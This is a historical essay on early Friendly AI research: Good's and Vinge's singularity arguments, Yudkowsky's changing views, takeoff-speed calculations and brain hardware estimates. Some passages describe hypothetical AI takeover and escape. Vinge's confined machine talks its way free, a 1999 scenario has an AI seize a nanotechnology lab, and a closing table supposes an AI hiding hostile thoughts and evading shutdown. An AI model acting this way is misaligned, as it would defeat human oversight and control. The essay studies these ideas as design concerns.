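# Friendly AI research in the 2000s and the dispute over takeoff speed

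## The people, the institutions and the basic ideas

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an artificial intelligence that benefits humans, does not harm them, and stays that way however capable it becomes. Yudkowsky, a mostly self-educated American, was twenty when he co-founded the Singularity Institute in the summer of 2000, and the small nonprofit spent much of the following decade studying how to build such a system. Its members imagined a machine that would rewrite its own code and get better at doing so with each revision. They thought the computers it needed would soon be available, and that it might go from modest ability to an intelligence far beyond any human's within weeks or hours. Its builders would then have no time to correct its goals. Other transhumanists objected to parts of this picture almost at once, and AI researchers and economists joined them later.

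### Good and Vinge

The idea that machines might surpass their makers is older than any of these people's work. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and to a 1959 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that later writers repeat. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its products could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine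 before the end of the twentieth century, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry working in parallel. He believed that human survival depended on building it early. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that many quotations of the passage leave out.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the event its usual name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) used "the Singularity" for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and existing models of the future stop working. He listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of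 the brain. Three of the four depended largely on hardware, and given the steady growth of computing power, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based his expectation of a runaway on an analogy between humans and animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected that minds running such simulations faster still would widen the gap again and use part of their ability to create their successors. He wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later and admitted he had only analogies to offer.

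Neither Good nor Vinge showed how fast machine self-improvement would go. A machine that took ten years to design a slightly better successor would satisfy Good's premises just as well as one that took an afternoon. Vinge even described how runaway improvement might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, hardware might level off long before it matched a brain.

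Vernor Vinge was gloomier than I. J. Good about controlling such a machine. He compared confining it to putting a person under house arrest with jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over years of its own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also considered building rules into the machine's mind, like the laws that govern robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and human competition would then favor less restricted and more dangerous versions. Yudkowsky's project amounts to an attempt to avoid that choice by building a machine that needs no guarding because it has no wish to harm anyone.

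### The vocabulary of the dispute

In 2001 the Foresight Institute, a group that promoted nanotechnology, posted a notice from Yudkowsky under the heading *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. It defined a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". A seed AI starts below human level. In recursive self-improvement, each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one. This differs from ordinary progress in software because the system being improved also does the improving. A faster compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into machine code, saves programmers some time but does not make anyone better at inventing compilers.

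"Takeoff" is the rise from a seed AI, or from AI of roughly human ability, to superintelligence. In a hard takeoff, the rise is too fast for people to respond; in its 2001 texts, the institute put it at weeks or hours. In a soft takeoff, it takes years or decades, so governments, firms and rival laboratories can react while it is happening, and engineers can repair a flawed system after seeing it misbehave. More has to be right at the start of a hard takeoff, because people can choose only the goals the seed AI has when the rise begins and whatever ability it has to correct them.

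The institute held that those goals could not be a set of restraints. Its introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), criticizes fiction for showing obedience as something people impose on a machine against its innate nature. Humans are born with a nature shaped by millions of years of evolution, but an AI has only what its programmers put there or what grows from it, so neither resentment nor kindness will appear in the source code by itself. Programmers who surround an AI with coercive safeguards are therefore guarding against a resistance that need not exist, and if it does exist, the safeguards come too late: "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." The task is to build a mind that wants to be benevolent and to remain so. Yudkowsky (2001) set out a book-length design in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

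### The mailing lists and the institute

Most of the early argument took place among the Extropians, a transhumanist movement that began in California in the late 1980s. Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging and fixed intelligence. The Extropians were also very optimistic about markets and science. Their email list attracted programmers, scientists and philosophers who were willing to discuss superintelligence in detail when few academics were.

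Yudkowsky posted there before he started lists of his own. The first message on his list SL4 went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the wiki Timelines. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how startling people find future technologies, and the list was for readers who already took superintelligence for granted. A third forum, the AGI list, formed around the researcher Ben Goertzel. AGI means artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle many kinds of problem as humans do, unlike programs that play chess or read handwriting.

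Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) on 27 July 2000. Accounts of its original purpose differ. Its successor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now says the goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In tax filings for 2000 to 2006, quoted by Timelines, the institute said its mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Organizations file such forms after the year has ended, and by then Yudkowsky's views were shifting, so each description may have been accurate at a different time. In September 2000, five weeks after the founding, he marked large parts of his January strategy document as obsolete, partly because his thinking about AI had changed.

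The institute stayed small. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and held its first large fundraiser that winter, with the investor Peter Thiel matching gifts up to $100,000. It held its first Singularity Summit, a public conference, at Stanford in 2006, and changed its name to MIRI in 2013.

The same few people appear throughout the early debates. Max More, a British-born philosopher, helped found the Extropian movement and was its main theorist. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked in AI research, started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006. He and Yudkowsky argued there about takeoff in 2008, and MIRI republished their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Eugen Leitl (Eugene in some archives), a German chemist by training, was one of the most persistent posters on the Extropians list. Samantha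 Atkins, a software engineer who wrote on several of the lists, was not one of the institute's founders despite the shared surname. Ben Goertzel ran a company, Webmind, that was trying to build a general AI. He was the institute's research director from 2007 to 2010, though he disagreed with Yudkowsky on much. Bill Hibbard worked on scientific visualization software at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and wrote about the control of superintelligent machines from outside the transhumanist circle.

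### Yudkowsky's change of mind

For about four years before he turned to Friendly AI, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible and thought it would be moral without any special effort. He described this period in a series of blog posts in September 2008, now on the site Read the Sequences. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls meeting the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and deciding at once to spend his life bringing it about. He was not persuaded by the objection that clever people are not always good. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and that a chimpanzee cannot follow the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard puzzle about when cooperation is worthwhile. He concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality" with it.

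By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Either life has a meaning or it does not. If it does not, every outcome has a value of zero. Write *p* for the probability that life has meaning. The expected value of an action *a* is then

EV(*a*) = *p* × V(*a*, if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The second term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect a choice, and one can act as though life were known to have meaning. Humans have argued for millennia about what that meaning is without settling it, but a superintelligence could find out. Building one is therefore right if anything is. A critic who warns that it might kill everyone must be saying either that killing everyone is right or that nothing is right, in which case the warning has no force.

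The older Yudkowsky found many faults in this reasoning. One is that the calculation does not depend on the value being zero, since a meaningless world in which every outcome was worth 100 would also cancel out. Another, more important for AI, is that his younger self had assumed that whatever makes an action right must also compel any mind that understands it, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically do the right thing. He neither argued for this assumption nor noticed he was making it.

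*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's strategy in those years as building any superintelligence as quickly as possible, by any method that might work, including evolutionary programming and improvised heuristics. He preferred to try them all at once in an open-source Manhattan Project. He also feared that nanotechnology weapons would arrive first and destroy civilization.

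Yudkowsky's views began to change in 2000 because of an objection he thought was minor. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes his realization that some people might prefer not to die at the hands of an AI even if life had no meaning. His theory implied that nothing is right in a meaningless world, so there would be no special reason to respect that preference. But people who held it would have grounds to oppose his project and support a rival that respected their wish, and he had counted on a project that nobody could reasonably oppose. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and presumably wanted to stay alive. So he set out to specify a fallback morality for the AI in case there was no universal one for it to discover. This was his first attempt to say in technical terms what a machine should value, and he credits the change in his views far more to that attempt than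 to his reasons for making it.

The old view survived for a while alongside the new work. He recalls that in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan, and the institute still meant to start programming as soon as it had the money. The institute's publications sounded firmer. *What is Friendly AI?* already told programmers that benevolence takes deliberate effort, though it described that effort as small compared with the work of creating AI at all.

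Yudkowsky broke fully with his earlier views late in 2002, when he grasped the idea of an optimization process. *My Naturalistic Awakening* defines this as any process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible. Natural selection does so without foresight, and human intelligence does so with it. A device in a science fiction story he was writing worked like neither, and this third example helped him see what all three had in common. A powerful optimizer needs a model that connects actions with outcomes and a utility function that ranks those outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer the world somewhere else, and nothing in the machinery, however intelligent, picks the right function. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools with no use, such as computers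 without programs to run.

According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky decided to stop and to say that he was not ready to write an AI. The institute had launched Flare, a programming language for writing one, in July 2001 and canceled it in 2003. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, questioned the new caution in the comments under the 2008 essay. He replied that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to finish before the others. He added that anyone who worked on the problem without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things.

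In these essays, Yudkowsky recalls his past to teach readers how to admit error. He warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. Documents from the time support the outline of his account. He gave a talk on Friendly AI in 2000 and finished a book on it in 2001, and MIRI says it turned to the problem in 2000–2003. The Wikipedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's focus on AI risk to 2005, which is hard to reconcile with the book.

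### Two kinds of doubt

His critics rejected different assumptions. Some doubted the fast takeoff, as Goertzel did from the start. Yudkowsky (2000), in an October message to the Extropians list, described him as expecting a Friendly AI that would gain intelligence slowly and go on operating within a human economy. A slow takeoff would leave time for trial and error, so it would be much less urgent to perfect the goal system in advance.

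Others accepted that machines might quickly escape human control and doubted that anyone could build a reliably Friendly one. Vinge's remarks about rules and competition suggest this view. For those who hold it, a fast takeoff makes the problem worse, and the natural conclusion is to prevent or regulate such machines, or to improve human minds first.

Yudkowsky answered the two groups differently. He hoped to persuade Goertzel of the rapid scenario, but he would settle for agreement "that it makes sense to overdesign for that scenario", because a design that could survive a hard takeoff should also survive a gentle one. This argument didn't address critics who believed that no design would hold, so for them he had to show that a goal system could survive rewriting itself.

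## The case for a sudden takeoff and the hardware estimates behind it, 1996–2001

The critics who expected a slow rise were disputing Yudkowsky's belief in a sudden takeoff, which he had held since his teens. He defended it first with an argument about the speed of computers and later with one about programs that redesign themselves. He could not derive a date from either argument without estimating how much computing power a mind requires. By January 2001 he had cut that estimate so sharply that he was talking about a Singularity in 2008.

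### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Yudkowsky put the essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the web in November 1996. Announcing it in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) described its purpose as driving home how incomprehensible smarter-than-human minds would be. The essay opens with its argument about speed, in lines that the blogger Laurel Papworth (2005) quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. The argument begins with the familiar observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Because engineers have to produce each doubling, Yudkowsky restates this as a doubling every two years of work, and then every two *subjective* years of work. A subjective year is the amount of thinking a person does in a year, so a mind running at twice human speed completes one in six months.

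Suppose that AIs equal to human engineers take over the research and run on the chips they design. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After *n* doublings, 4/2ⁿ years remain, so after eight, when the machines think 256 times as fast as people, less than six days are left.

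The same lines give 2021 as the year computers would match the raw power of the brain. That date may have been added after 1996, since a commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a list on the website LessWrong, could find no version of the essay older than one updated in 2000. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls the essay's idea a speed explosion and credits it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. He treats it as logically independent of the intelligence explosion that Good described, because machines could get faster without getting cleverer.

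The sum is correct, but it depends on every doubling taking the same amount of thought. If each one takes *r* times as much thought as the last, the calendar times become 2, 2(*r*/2), 2(*r*/2)², … years, and for *r* below 2 they add up to 4/(2 − *r*) years. Yudkowsky's series has *r* = 1, while at *r* = 1.5 the total is eight years. At *r* = 2 the rising difficulty cancels out the rising speed, and chips go on doubling every two years indefinitely, just as they did when people designed them. There was already reason to think 1 was too low. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) noted that a new chip took about 400 engineers, that the industry was spending $20 to $30 billion a year on research, and that such figures had been growing, so the steady doublings of the past had needed more and more human thought.

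The argument also assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time. But chip factories have to be built and wafers processed, and a faster designer does not speed up the chemistry. If half a year of each two-year doubling is physical work like this, the first ten doublings take about eight years instead of just under four, and the pace settles at one doubling every six months. That would still be extremely fast, but it is exponential growth, so there is no date on which the speed becomes infinite.

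Even if all its assumptions hold, the series starts with machines that already match human engineers, and three years later they think only four times as fast, so people would have time to notice and respond. In 2001 the Singularity Institute described a rise from modest ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, which required a separate argument about software.

### "Sharp snaps and bottlenecks"

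Yudkowsky worked out that argument in 1998, after Max More and Robin Hanson questioned whether human-level AI would quickly lead to anything smarter. On 8 September he told Hanson that a seed AI would move through "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", and that any slow progress would come from its programmers or added hardware. He reasoned that each gain in intelligence either does or does not make the program efficient enough to gain more.

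In a longer essay, *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the process in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the hardware available to the AI. It is limited in the short term, even if the AI can use the whole Internet, because better chips take months to arrive. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power. Power and efficiency together determine the AI's intelligence, and a more intelligent AI is better at improving its own code, which raises its efficiency again.

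The outcome then depends on how steeply efficiency rises with intelligence. Where the slope is nearly flat, the gains shrink until the AI hits a bottleneck and stops improving. At what Yudkowsky called the Transcend Point, each gain leads to another that is at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going. Further on, the AI becomes intelligent enough to increase its power too, by designing better circuits or developing nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules).

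A simplified version shows why he expected so little middle ground. Let each gain in intelligence produce a further gain *k* times its size. An initial gain of 1 then grows to

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is less than 1,

and grows without limit if *k* is 1 or more. When *k* is 0.5, the AI ends up with twice the original gain. At 0.9 it ends up with ten times as much, and at 0.99 a hundred times. Near the threshold, a slight improvement in the code makes an enormous difference to how far the AI gets.

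Whether self-improvement sustains itself makes much less difference to how long the AI takes. If each round lasts a month and adds 5 percent to the AI's ability, the process sustains itself and so counts as a snap, but ability doubles only about every fourteen months, which is a soft takeoff. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in his message to Hanson, writing that a seed AI might be slow enough for people to watch the snap "in slow motion". To conclude that the rise would happen within hours, he also had to assume that each round is very short, because the AI works at electronic speed and can rewrite itself without waiting for anything in the outside world.

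The value of *k* can also cross the threshold over time. A program that makes the easiest improvements first will find the later ones harder, but its growing skill will make them easier. If the two effects roughly balance, progress could be gradual for a long time. Yudkowsky thought such a balance unlikely. He told Hanson that positive feedback makes even smooth processes sharp. However, compound interest is also positive feedback, and savings accounts grow gradually.

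Yudkowsky drew his evidence from history. He saw evolution as long periods of stability broken by sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe. He thought AI research had followed the same pattern, with a few big wins "in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He counted among the wins EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks ranging from games to circuit design. When Hanson pointed to the gradual growth of human knowledge and ability, Yudkowsky answered that the comparison did not hold, because evolution improving humans is one system working on another, whereas a seed AI works on itself. The same objection applies to his Cro-Magnon example, since the Cro-Magnons did not redesign their own brains. He explained his confidence by saying, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". Nobody had yet built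 the system, and he agreed that the argument was far from certain.

Yudkowsky guessed that the last serious bottleneck was architecture, the overall plan by which the parts of a mind fit together. An AI would have to understand its own architecture to write new abilities rather than only tune the ones it had. EURISKO had got stuck because it could not program itself to work in new fields. An AI that understood its architecture could, for instance, give itself what Yudkowsky called a codic cortex, which would perceive program code as directly as the visual cortex perceives shapes. He thought an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human, since it would combine human thought with a computer's speed and accuracy. As an illustration, he imagined Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, wondering how to get a queen to a certain square and having a million moves checked for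 him in a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky therefore expected the snap to start below human level and continue past it without a pause.

He took very seriously the objection that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, perhaps because there is a universal bottleneck at that level. It embarrassed him because he had himself proposed that any simple enhancement of the human mind must carry an evolutionary cost, or evolution would already have made it. He answered that people do not wire their own brains. Genes and a much simpler growth process do the wiring, so the human level is a bottleneck for that process. Still, he conceded in 1998 that a seed AI might stay at the human level while hardware doubled two or three more times, a delay of at most ten years.

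The size of the snap depended partly on how well people had written the first version, because poor programming might delay the takeoff and then make it more abrupt. Suppose a clumsy seed AI needs a hundred times the power of a human brain to work at all. Once it learns to run as efficiently as a brain, it needs only 1 percent of its hardware for what it already does and can use the other 99 percent to grow. A well-written AI that equals a person on a tenth of the brain's power has no such reserve. Later writers called this kind of spare capacity hardware overhang.

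In *The next 100 months*, a playful message written in October, Yudkowsky (1999) described how he hoped the Singularity would happen. On 8 January 2008 the institute runs its seed AI on the planet's spare computing power, which computer owners donate to a charity one day each month. The AI breaks through its bottleneck at nine in the morning. By ten it has taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, by eleven a self-copying machine is spreading through the atmosphere, and at two in the afternoon the Singularity arrives, with "No time to panic." Physical work takes up most of those five hours, and the schedule depends on a basement laboratory producing in an hour a device that nobody had ever made.

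Yudkowsky proposed a less exotic route in *Creating Friendly AI*. He argued that an AI that could predict how proteins fold could design molecular machinery and have commercial laboratories synthesize the DNA and proteins for it. How long the AI then waited would depend on how quickly the laboratories filled the order. He also wrote that he considered an "ultrarapid takeoff" the most likely outcome, as well as the cautious one to design for.

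### From a deadline to a forecast

In January 2000, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set 2010 as the target for completing a seed AI and called 2005 preferable. Yudkowsky meant the target as a deadline, because he thought AI had to arrive before the nanotechnology weapons he feared. He wrote that 2010 was not the most likely date, and that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020.

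Under Yudkowsky's commercial plan, volunteers would write the core of an AI as open-source software, which anyone may copy and change. Companies would use it for unglamorous work such as finding bugs in programs, and the money and talent this attracted would support further progress. The final program would run on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky had once meant to spread it across the Internet, but he dropped the idea because such a public project would invite protest and regulation. After the institute was founded, he scaled the plan down to a private research team because he thought his newer designs might need fewer resources.

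His forecast changed along with the plan. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, another member of the mailing list, remarked that the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008. Yudkowsky replied on 17 January that the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late. His main reason was that he had once pictured a worldwide effort pooling its computers, but now believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers wired together. Nanotechnology had also advanced much faster than he expected, and cognitive science and commercial AI somewhat faster.

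He had also changed his question. He used to joke that it was absurd to expect a pension, and now he asked how soon he would need to do something to get it done before the Singularity. For that question, it is sensible to pick an early date even without new evidence, so part of the shift from 2025 to 2008 may have been a change from predicting to planning. The remaining reason on his list was a claim about the brain.

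### The brain at 200 hertz

Yudkowsky assumed that neurons work at about 200 steps a second, so a chain of neurons can complete only a hundred sequential steps in half a second. Many calculations need thousands of sequential steps, and a brain that must finish them in time has to spread the work over vast numbers of neurons working in parallel. He compared this to running a spreadsheet on a 200-hertz processor, which would need massively parallel hardware to do what one ordinary fast chip does alone. On this view, most of the brain's capacity compensates for its slow parts, and a machine with fast parts can manage without it. He lowered his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude", a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

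The following day Yudkowsky mentioned his earlier figure, 10¹⁷ operations a second, with 2025 as the date. He did not publish a calculation linking the cut to his new date, but we can reconstruct one from his numbers. A factor of 1,000 is about 10 doublings, and a factor of 10,000 is about 13. If computing power doubles every 18 months, those doublings take about 15 and 20 years, which moves the date from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010, a range that includes his new date of 2008.

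The match is suggestive, though he had other reasons too and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. In *Creating Friendly AI* he wrote that the power of a single chip doubled "every couple of years or so". At two years per doubling, the same cut would make the necessary hardware available 20 to 27 years earlier, between 1998 and 2005.

His numbers can also be checked against the Beowulf cluster. The cut leaves a requirement of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second. Yudkowsky put a single chip in March 2001 at about a billion operations a second, so a cluster of a thousand machines would have delivered 10¹², a tenth to a hundredth of the requirement. With 18-month doublings, a cluster of the same size would have reached about 2.5 × 10¹³ in 2008, which is within the required range. A group with a large budget might have afforded one, but an ordinary charity would have struggled unless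 the new design needed much less computing power than the reduced estimate for a brain.

Samantha Atkins called the 200-hertz argument an interesting theory but asked for a write-up, evidence and, if possible, peer review. She also asked to see the project's development plans, funding and staff. Yudkowsky answered that he had said only that he *thought* he knew how to build a seed AI, and that writing it down and hiring engineers would take time. The institute first needed tax-exempt status, then a design detailed enough for engineers to start on, then money. He wrote of the brain argument, "I'm not making a career out of that argument", and said he hadn't made one out of the 10¹⁷ figure either. He saw it as his responsibility to choose the best argument he could find, reviewed or not, and make his best guess.

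That is a fair way to form a private opinion, but Atkins had reason to press him, because the cut is a very strong claim. Going from 10¹⁷ operations to 10¹⁴ requires 99.9 percent of what the brain does to be overhead that a fast machine can skip, and going to 10¹³ requires 99.99 percent. Some of the brain's work plainly isn't overhead. The eye processes about a million points of an image at once, and a computer that processes them one at a time still has to process them all.

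### Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates

The eye was where the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started. The retina does a job that engineers had learned to copy: it picks out edges and movement. About a million nerve fibers leave it, each reporting on one patch of the image, and it handles roughly ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer matching the retina would need

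1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole.

Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined moves at a speed equal to about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second on a general-purpose computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the check shows only that the estimate is not absurd. The scaling from retina to brain is a larger risk, because it works only if a cubic centimeter of tissue that handles language or planning is as easy to imitate as one that finds edges.

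Bostrom used Moravec's number as his lower figure and calculated a higher one. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 connections each, a connection carries around 100 signals a second, and he allowed five bits for each signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷, the same number Yudkowsky used before he reduced it. The higher figure is a thousand times the lower because it covers simulating every neuron separately. The lower figure works out to only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which is too few to simulate one, so it is enough only if efficient programs can reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together.

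Moravec's estimate therefore already includes a large reduction in computing power from clever programming. Yudkowsky reached a similar total by another method, and applying his reduction to Moravec's number as well, to get 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹, would probably count much of the same reduction twice. Bostrom also saw a problem with the lower figure. Engineers must know what a group of neurons does before they can replace it with a short program. If they can learn this only by building a whole artificial brain, the reduction comes too late for the first human-level AI.

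| Estimate | Operations a second | When the hardware arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 2020s, in cheap machines |
| Bostrom, lower | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008, in the best supercomputers |
| Bostrom, upper | 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024, in the best supercomputers |
| Yudkowsky, before the cut | 10¹⁷ | 2025 |
| Yudkowsky, after the cut | 10¹³–10¹⁴ | 2005–2010, reconstructed from his figures |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power agrees with Bostrom's lower estimate, but their dates differ by more than a decade because they had different computers in mind. Moravec expected supercomputers to be powerful enough within ten years, but he doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He based his date on when the price of an artificial brain would fall to about $1,000. Bostrom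 allowed up to ten extra years for AI researchers to get access to suitable machines. His estimate for the software, which he called a wild guess, was that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012. Yudkowsky's date of 2008 required a suitable machine, a willing owner and a finished design by that year.

Part of the forecast soon came true. In October 2005 Bostrom added a note that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, passing Moravec's estimate well within the predicted period. He added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Either the estimate was too low or the hardware had arrived without the software, and the machine's speed alone was not enough to tell which. In the same note he discussed Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue in fine biological detail, and calculated that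 simulating a whole brain at that level would need 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. 10¹⁹ is a million times 10¹³, a gap that would take about thirty years to close at 18 months per doubling. In 2008 Bostrom wrote that he gave superintelligence less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033.

### Why more hardware might make things worse

Yudkowsky thought the computing power needed for AI depended on how intelligent the researchers were, so he did not treat any of these numbers as a fixed threshold. The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* contrasts this with the usual view, in which AI appears once computing power passes the level of the human brain. In his view, the intelligence researchers need to create AI starts far above human level and falls as computers improve, because brute force can make up for missing insight. Among competing projects, the one with the most intelligent researchers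 succeeds first, when the required level falls to theirs.

He then asked whether more hardware also makes it easier to build a *Friendly* AI, and set out five variables:

1. The intelligence needed to create AI, which falls as computing power rises.
2. The intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness, which he took to stay constant.
3. The intelligence needed to apply such a theory once somebody has it.
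4. The intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary at all.
5. How much differences in intelligence between teams affect their progress, compared with differences in funding and luck.

While computers are weak, only exceptionally able people can build an AI, and Yudkowsky hoped that such people could solve Friendliness too. Anyone who could get a mind to run on a Pentium III, a common desktop chip of the time, would be "vastly smarter than I am", he wrote, and would hopefully know far more about Friendliness. As hardware improves, building an AI comes to require less skill than making it safe, and people who can do only the first get close to succeeding. If the cleverest teams still move fastest at that point, humanity is safer but still at risk. If money matters more than ability, safety depends on how many AI researchers have learned and accepted a good theory of Friendliness.

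He thought that, given far more computing power than necessary, "any good hacker" might be able to create an AI. Somebody might even create one by accident on a single computer with a thousand times a brain's power, or on a network with a million times a brain's power. More hardware would also raise the top speed of a hard takeoff and might let it begin while the AI was less intelligent. He concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI shortly after AI of any kind became computationally feasible. If the hardware was only a few years away, as he had estimated that January, work would have to start almost at once.

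The argument depends on Yudkowsky's claim that more computing power does not make Friendliness easier. He defended it by saying that Friendliness is a matter of architecture, content and depth of understanding, none of which raw computing power supplies. That is plausible for a theory worked out on paper, but less so for one that researchers improve by testing, because faster computers let them build more and better experimental AIs, watch how they go wrong and try again. Yudkowsky expected his theory to improve "with time and experience". He also wrote that a more intelligent AI would bring more intelligence to learning what Friendliness requires, provided that it wanted to learn. More computing power might therefore help with teaching an AI good values but do little to solve the harder problem of making it want them.

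By his own account, he was also too optimistic in another respect. When computing power is plentiful, programmers can breed an AI by directed evolution, generating many variants and keeping the best. He considered Friendliness harder to achieve that way than by deliberate design, so the difficulty would rise as computing power grew. He had predicted that a project designing its AI by hand would spend at least ten times as many hours on the rest of the system as on Friendliness, so careful teams would fall only slightly behind careless ones. With directed evolution, Friendliness could become the largest part of the work, and a team that skipped it would win the race. He wrote that humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, but not a hundred.

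Whether delay is harmful also depends on what people do with the time. Yudkowsky's variables change with computing power, while progress on a theory of Friendliness depends on how many years researchers spend on it. If nobody works on the theory, better hardware makes an unsafe AI easier to build each year, with no progress on Friendliness to offset the danger. If capable people do work on it, a delay in building AI gives them longer to finish, and once they have published a theory, others need only the skill to apply it. This is a strong reason to start work on Friendliness early, but a much weaker reason to build AI early. Yudkowsky's case for building AI quickly relied on his fear that nanotechnology would otherwise cause a catastrophe first.

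## Creating Friendly AI, 2001: a design for an AI that keeps its goals

Yudkowsky began work on a theory of Friendliness in September 2000, planning a short offshoot of a longer paper on how to program an AI. On 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians list that the offshoot had taken eight months and grown to more than twice the length of the parent paper. He issued version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June. Ben Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. The policy chapter contains the argument about computing power and a case against government regulation. Most of the rest is a design for an AI's goals, with diagrams and worked probabilities but no program.

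### The toll bridge

An accountant planning a toll bridge is being cautious if she assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay to cross it. An engineer designing the same bridge is being cautious if she assumes that ten times as many will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky used this comparison to explain why the assumptions he called "conservative" looked so extreme. A cautious forecaster expects AI to change little, while a cautious designer prepares for the heaviest load. He set the two kinds of caution side by side, and these are the main contrasts:

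| Subject | Cautious forecast | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, with human help | Rapid and self-directed, with no human input |
| Takeoff | Months or years to pass human level | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| Changes that Friendliness must survive | Minor | Drastic, including changes of philosophy |
| Physical power | The AI needs human cooperation | The AI has its own nanotechnology |
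| The AI's thoughts | People can observe them | The AI could probably hide hostile ones |
| Errors | Someone can pull the plug | The first version must make no unrecoverable error |
| The programmers | They understand the problem | They make basic philosophical mistakes |

A designer who accepts the last column must give up most of the usual precautions. She cannot rely on the AI being too unintelligent to find a loophole or too weak to escape, and she cannot protect people by teaching it falsehoods.

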